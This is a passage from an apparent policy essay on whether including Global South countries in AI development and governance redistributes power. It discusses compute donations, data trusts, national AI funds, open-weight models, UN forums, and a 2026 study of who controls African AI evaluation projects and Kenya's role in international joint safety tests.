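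Some donors already share computing power. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) quotes Italy's ambassador to Kenya on the distribution of 1.5 million GPU hours with Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, along with credits for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. A GPU hour is one hour on one chip of the kind used to train AI models, so the total equals about 171 chips running for a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours to train V3, a single model known for its low cost. The donated computing power is useful to start-ups adapting smaller models, but the donors own the machines and can decline to renew the gift.

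A data trust would address ownership more directly. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which Chan wrote with Herbie Bradley and Nitarshan Rajkumar, proposes a public trust that would collect training data from the internet and license it to AI companies for a percentage of the revenue from their models. The public would gain income and some say over how companies use the data. The scheme depends on companies being unable to train on data from elsewhere, so the paper discusses verifying what went into a model, regulation, and incentives to use the trust. Restricting companies to the trust's data would be hard because they have already collected much of the internet. The trust would also need a rule for dividing the money between countries, and dividing it by volume of text would favour those that already have the most online.

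Okolo later pursued similar ideas as a co-author of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, which distinguishes sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing financial proceeds. Only sharing proceeds is redistribution in the ordinary economic sense. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) gives a reason for sharing them: the profits of a leading AI firm may depend on workers, data, minerals and public research in many countries, so the country where the firm is headquartered has no exclusive claim to them. Possible instruments include royalties, taxes withheld where the income arises, and internationally governed funds. All of these require either that the governments now collecting the tax consent or that a poorer country have enough bargaining power to impose its own.

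### National programmes and the Africa AI Fund

Governments have been more willing to spend at home. In March 2024, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers, and in 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a Bangalore start-up, to build a large language model for Indian languages. This resembles the paper's policy of public infrastructure and support for domestic firms, but India has also welcomed large investments by Google and Microsoft. India meets the conditions for import substitution better than most countries because it has many engineers and a huge home market.

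African governments are moving in the same direction. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) describes their policy shifting from ethics, digital literacy and start-up incubation to cloud infrastructure, control over data, regional computing capacity and local-language models.

The largest plan is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which ministers and officials from 52 countries endorsed in Kigali in April 2025. According to AI Expo Africa's text of the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fund would invest in infrastructure, African companies, training and research. The signatories also promised "sovereign" computing infrastructure and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, which is close to import substitution. They set no limits on foreign profits. The money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources, and richer countries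 would not be obliged to contribute.

News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) found that the fund was still mostly a plan in January 2026. It had no binding funding formula and no public timetable for raising capital, and the structure of the council meant to oversee it was unclear. African public debt averaged 66% of national output in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. Even if fully raised, the fund would be little more than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2024.

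Smaller schemes have since appeared. allAfrica's *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) covers a joint programme of the bank and the United Nations Development Programme. Sean Whitehead reported on three others in November 2026: *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, on a proposal by the African Development Bank's former president; *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*; and *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund*, on a private fund whose name is easy to confuse with the Kigali fund's.

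| Scheme | Planned sum | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | No funding formula or timetable in January |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year for ten years | Launched in February, due to begin with five countries |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | $10 billion | Proposed in November |
| Morocco's start-up fund | $256 million | Planned in November |
| Enza Capital's AI Africa Fund | $60 million | About $21 million raised by November |

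Only the smallest of these schemes is reported to have raised a specific sum. A former head of the development bank was proposing another multibillion-dollar fund in November, which also suggests that the Kigali fund had not filled the need. The AI 10 Billion Initiative is further along, but its sponsors say that the capital already exists among governments, development banks and investors and needs "a shared focus". They are mainly coordinating existing money, and their $1 billion a year for the whole continent would pay for about one leading model at the forecast cost.

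### Does a country need to own its AI?

One objection to redistributing power is that a country may be able to benefit from AI without building models, just as it can benefit from electricity without making turbines. According to allAfrica, the African Development Bank projects up to $1 trillion in extra output by 2035 from adopting AI, with 58% of the gain in agriculture, trade, manufacturing, finance and health. Farmers and clinics need tools that are cheap and work well, whoever owns them, and limits on foreign companies could make those tools more expensive or worse.

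Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, strengthen the objection. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download a model, adapt it to a local language and run it without paying the developer for each use.

Okolo replies, in an interview with the AI Now Institute, that a company may offer a government low prices for the first couple of years, but the system can become unaffordable as use grows, and the government will have spent money that could have gone to pressing social problems. Contracts may also give the company access to sensitive data through clauses that officials lack the expertise to understand. She adds that Meta, which promotes its open-weight models, has helped draft national AI strategies in countries such as Nigeria. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues more broadly that uneven infrastructure keeps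 lower-income countries as consumers of AI, dependent on innovation from abroad.

The warning about prices applies strongly to services that a company runs on its own servers, but much less to open-weight models, because a developer can't raise the price of a copy that a ministry has already downloaded. The ministry still needs chips or a rented cloud to run the model, and still relies on the developer to publish a better one. As Okolo points out, open-weight models are also less open than open-source ones. Without the training data and code, local engineers can adjust a model but can't fully inspect or rebuild it.

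For most poorer countries, adapting open models looks like a better use of scarce money than training a leading model. It takes local engineers, data and some computing power, which the paper's industrial policy would also fund first. Okolo now urges governments to choose feasible projects over lofty ones, and to ask their peers whether small language models have served them better than a large national model sponsored by a company such as OpenAI. This could give a country real control over how it uses AI, while leaving most of the profits from building the leading models with those who earn them now.

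## How has the argument fared in debates on global AI governance?

Many writers on AI governance now argue that inclusion can fail to redistribute power. The 2021 paper accounts for only a little of this, because most of them reached that conclusion in other ways.

### Who took up the paper

The first response, Royer's (2021) *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development (Research Summary)*, appeared a day before the AAAI workshop. It summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that explains AI ethics to the public. The institute reprinted it in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Chan and colleagues had asked for more focus on redistributing power, but Royer went further and concluded that true global inclusion "cannot be done without" it. Royer also quotes the poet Audre Lorde's line that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's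 house. The line fits poorly with import substitution, which Royer endorses in the same paragraph, because import substitution means acquiring those tools.

At least two papers cite the 2021 paper. *At the Tensions of South and North* (Png, 2022) quotes its opening claim about who is best placed to profit from AI, and cites it again on the need to analyse power. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) cites it once, alongside Sloane and colleagues, for calls to look at unequal power as well as participation. Neither discusses import substitution or the other remedies the 2021 paper proposes.

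The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) cites Okolo's 2023 chapter, but Okolo was one of the report's writers. A 2026 study of AI testing, discussed below, cites the chapter but not the 2021 paper. Okolo and Raji do the same, even though Okolo co-wrote the paper. A full count would probably find more citations, but the ones above suggest a modest influence. The citing works use the diagnosis but not the industrial policy.

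### Png's paradox of participation

Png took the phrase "paradox of participation" from development studies, where Frances Cleaver wrote in 1999 that there was little evidence that participation materially improved the lives of the most vulnerable people. In AI governance, the paradox is that a forum can include members from every region while harms continue and the same parties still control resources, the agenda and decisions.

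For Png, inclusion is the first step away from exclusion, and its purpose is to change who holds resources, sets the agenda and makes decisions. This gives "redistribution of power" a definition, which the 2021 paper never supplied. Suppose an international body offers Kenya a seat and a vote on a text that others have drafted, but no money for Kenyan experts to study it. Kenya would be included, but it would gain no resources, no say over the agenda, and only one vote on the decision.

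Png proposes that people and governments in the Global South challenge rules that exclude them, define the harms they experience, and build alternatives. They could do this through coalitions such as the Group of 77, whose members make up about two-thirds of the United Nations. But governments and citizens may want different things. When Kenya introduced a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took the government to court, arguing that the system violated privacy and equality. Including Kenya's government in global AI governance would not have given these groups representation. Global initiatives consult such groups, but often expect them to work unpaid.

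Png's paper is stronger on concepts than on evidence. It cites an inventory in which Europe and North America account for 58% of AI governance frameworks and Africa for 1.4%, which shows exclusion. To show the paradox, Png would need to follow a forum that did include poorer countries and find out what they gained, but the paper doesn't do this for any AI body.

### Who keeps the data

Birhane and colleagues look at particular projects and trace the argument's history back through Arnstein to British colonial rule in Africa, where officials governed through local chiefs and used the appearance of participation to claim legitimacy. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and Birhane did the research as a DeepMind intern, so the criticism was known inside large AI companies.

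Birhane and colleagues discuss Masakhane's translation project as one of their cases. Its members chose the research questions and voted on meeting agendas, but they also shared their data. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more computing power could use the data in their own products and capture most of the gain.

In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to let companies have the recordings and drew up rules requiring that any technology made from them be built by Māori and primarily benefit Māori. This shifted power without requiring anyone in a richer institution to give it up, because the community already held something companies wanted. However, refusing may mean that general-purpose systems continue to handle the language badly.

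Birhane and colleagues also warn against expecting too much from participation. A company's workshop can't replace a parliament or a court, because citizens have a right to hold those institutions, but not the company, to account.

### The case for a seat at the table

None of this makes exclusion a better policy. Adan wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (2023) shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, when most international talks took place in clubs of rich countries such as the G7. She starts with the reasons for keeping the clubs small, which are that small groups agree faster, a few countries produce most of the leading AI, and rules agreed among a few can spread later, as the European Union's data protection law did.

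She replies that AI capabilities spread too, so an agreement among today's leaders will eventually need many more countries. If a single country fails to stop the publication of software useful for designing biological weapons, everyone is at risk. Countries that help write the rules are more likely to keep them, and those left out may join a rival coalition, perhaps one led by China. Poorer countries also have expertise that the clubs lack, including experience of harms that are rarer in rich countries. Finally, she argues that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it deeply.

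Adan's historical examples are weaker than her reasoning. She suggests that two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, faltered because they excluded other countries. But opposition within rich countries also contributed substantially, since France's withdrawal did much to end the investment agreement in 1998 and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

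Most of these reasons appeal to the interests of the countries already included, and they would hold even if inclusion redistributed nothing. But they also suggest how inclusion could lead to redistribution. If an agreement on dangerous AI can't work without Nigeria or Indonesia, those governments can ask for something in return for joining, such as computing power or a say in the rules. Adan doesn't make this argument, but it follows from hers, and it is stronger for large countries than for small ones.

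### Asking for both

Later work tends to ask for participation and resources together. In *Voice and Access in AI* (2024), Adan, Trager and colleagues considered options ranging from building models domestically to "structured access", in which a country uses models that others have built and control. Structured access might give a country good tools without much power over them. The group of twelve, which included Okolo, also tried to accommodate the security and commercial worries of the leading AI states.

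Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, give a practical reason why representation is not enough. When people in poorer countries complain to a multinational about harm from an algorithm, they often reach a regional office that handles sales or local operations. The staff who could change the system work at headquarters, usually in the United States. Cai and Guan of Fudan University in Shanghai go further in *The Differentiated Global South* and define inclusive governance by "capability provision" instead of representation. By this they mean that a country can evaluate models, regulate what its government buys, build datasets and get computing power.

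Okolo and Raji call for "resource redistribution" as well as meaningful participation. They are fairly specific about decision-making, proposing rotating leadership of international forums, regional working groups with real power to decide, and oversight bodies on which Global Majority countries have equitable representation. Their funding proposals are less bold. They mostly ask Global Majority governments to pay for their own research centres, fellowships and travel to meetings, and they suggest "AI development bonds" to raise funds. A country that issues these bonds to foreign investors has to pay them back with interest. As in the 2021 paper, the proposals involve less redistribution than the term implies.

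Okolo has also grown more wary of companies. The 2021 paper advised them to work with grassroots groups. Before the February 2026 AI summit in India, she told the AI Now Institute that she always meets someone from the big AI companies in policy discussions, and that they influence regulation, for example by pushing governments to weaken data privacy rules. She also called it unreasonable that a health partnership between the US and Kenyan governments would give the United States access to sensitive Kenyan data for decades.

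She advises governments to exchange experience with their peers, partly because public databases of AI failures contain little context from outside the West. These exchanges cost little and could help a ministry spot a bad contract, but they don't provide computers or money.

### New Delhi and the United Nations

India's AI Impact Summit followed summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Okolo and Raji had welcomed India's hosting as a sign of more inclusive governance. A host has some influence over the agenda, one of the three items on Png's list.

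Maricarmen Sequera Buzarquis, of the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, was less impressed by the result. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, she reports that governments kept civil society organisations away from the negotiating tables in New Delhi, as they had in Paris the year before, and that neither summit's declaration was binding. Meanwhile, a coalition that includes TEDIC brought together more than 500 participants and about 120 speakers at its own events, but they had no say over the text. She writes as a campaigner who wanted a place in the talks. India's government was not excluded, so her complaint concerns who speaks within countries rather than which countries take part.

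The United Nations includes far more countries in AI governance discussions than the earlier, smaller groups did. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states, with a first meeting due in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue is for discussion, so neither can make binding rules.

Before the July meeting, TEDIC and its allies submitted recommendations. According to Sequera Buzarquis, civil society groups wanted regional meetings with real power over the agenda, testimony in local languages, and dedicated funding for testing AI in developing countries. Envoy's *Global AI Governance Must Start With Global AI Knowledge Creation*, an opinion piece, proposes an international research fund and a shared platform for datasets, models and computing time. These are requests for resources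 and decision rights, and they aren't evidence of how governments have responded. The seats and the consultation are well documented, but it is unclear from the evidence here whether any money or computing power has followed.

Sequera Buzarquis also states that no binding multilateral treaty on AI exists, but the Council of Europe's 2024 convention binds the countries that ratify it. The convention is still a good example of her wider complaint. Okolo and Raji report that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but that by July 2025 none of the 16 signatories was a Global Majority country.

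### Who can test AI independently?

The closest thing to a test of the 2021 thesis concerns AI evaluation, the work of measuring what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) asked whether Africans who take part in this work also control it. Adan had made the case for inclusion in 2023.

The study distinguishes design authority, which is control over what is tested and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the tests need. Adan and colleagues selected 12 African projects, carried out between November 2022 and December 2025, from more than 200 sources. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

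| Group | Projects | Who held power | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Two international joint tests, a Barcelona ultrasound study, a Georgia Tech audit of medical AI | Outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design | None in one joint test, minimal in the other; not assessed in the two medical studies |
| Dependent innovation | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench, a critique by the Kenyan firm Qhala, a Rwandan review | Africans led the design but did not control the resources for running tests | Partial in the first three; the last two ran no models |
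| Constrained independence | Lelapa, Sunbird, SAfriSenti | Africans led the design and controlled some or all of the resources | Partial for Lelapa, high for the other two |

Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages, is the clearest case of researchers designing a project without controlling the infrastructure it depends on. Masakhane's researchers designed it, but they used it to test OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The researchers could publish their findings, but they saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended their access.

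Only two of the 12 projects had high independence: Sunbird, in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, a South African university project. Sunbird studied speech recognition with about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. SAfriSenti's team analysed more than 115,000 tweets in five languages using university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Neither needed permission from the maker of a leading commercial model, so their independence doesn't show that a team in Kampala or Johannesburg could test such a model on terms it set itself. None of the 12 projects documents access to the internals of a company's closed model or to an unreleased version.

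Adan and colleagues stress that design authority alone never gave more than partial independence. They concede that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, but their coding rules also make the finding about design authority close to inevitable. A project rates as "partial" if it controls its design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. To rate "high", it must also control how the tests are run.

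Under the rules, a grant also counts as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but a company's free credits count only partly. This helps Sunbird, although Hewlett can decline to renew a grant much as Microsoft can decline to renew the credits that Lelapa uses. A stricter rule might have left SAfriSenti as the only project rated high. The study is more useful as a description of who controls the design and resources of evaluations. Of the ten projects that ran them, only two had African teams in charge of both.

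### Kenya's part in the joint tests

To find out whether this pattern was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded each member's role in three joint exercises of an international network of government AI safety institutes. The network has ten members, and Kenya is the only African one. The United States missed the third exercise, leaving 29 records.

The report on the first exercise, in November 2024, lists only its three leaders. In the second, in February 2025, Singapore ran the tests in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the scoring guide, while Kenyan staff annotated the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Kenya built ten new tasks for it on fraud, phishing and impersonation. France's was the only other institute outside the leadership to contribute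 new tasks.

Kenya's influence over the content had clearly grown, but Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and set the scoring method, and the reports mention no tests run by Kenya itself. Of the four institutes outside the leadership that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya ran no models. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best able to notice mistakes in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring, though this doesn't prove that the division of work caused the mistakes.

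Canada's role is the main reason not to read this as a simple split between rich and poor countries. Canada translated, annotated and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, but like Kenya, it has no recorded model runs in any exercise. Either country may have preferred that role. Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, which can't establish whether either did and may cover the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The same role could still have different implications for the two countries. Canada can presumably run such tests at home, while Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a long-term mandate but no publicly recorded dedicated computing power.

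More computers would not always help, however. In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans, and the paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images. Researchers in Spain did all the design and analysis on a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals lacked the specialists and institutional support for that work, and nobody had given them authority over it.

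Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in future joint tests lead the work on at least one category of harm, have direct access to the models, and keep the right to reuse the tools it helped build. This would cost far less than building a national AI industry, and the institutes that run the exercises could agree to it themselves. By October 2026, the network had published no further joint exercises.
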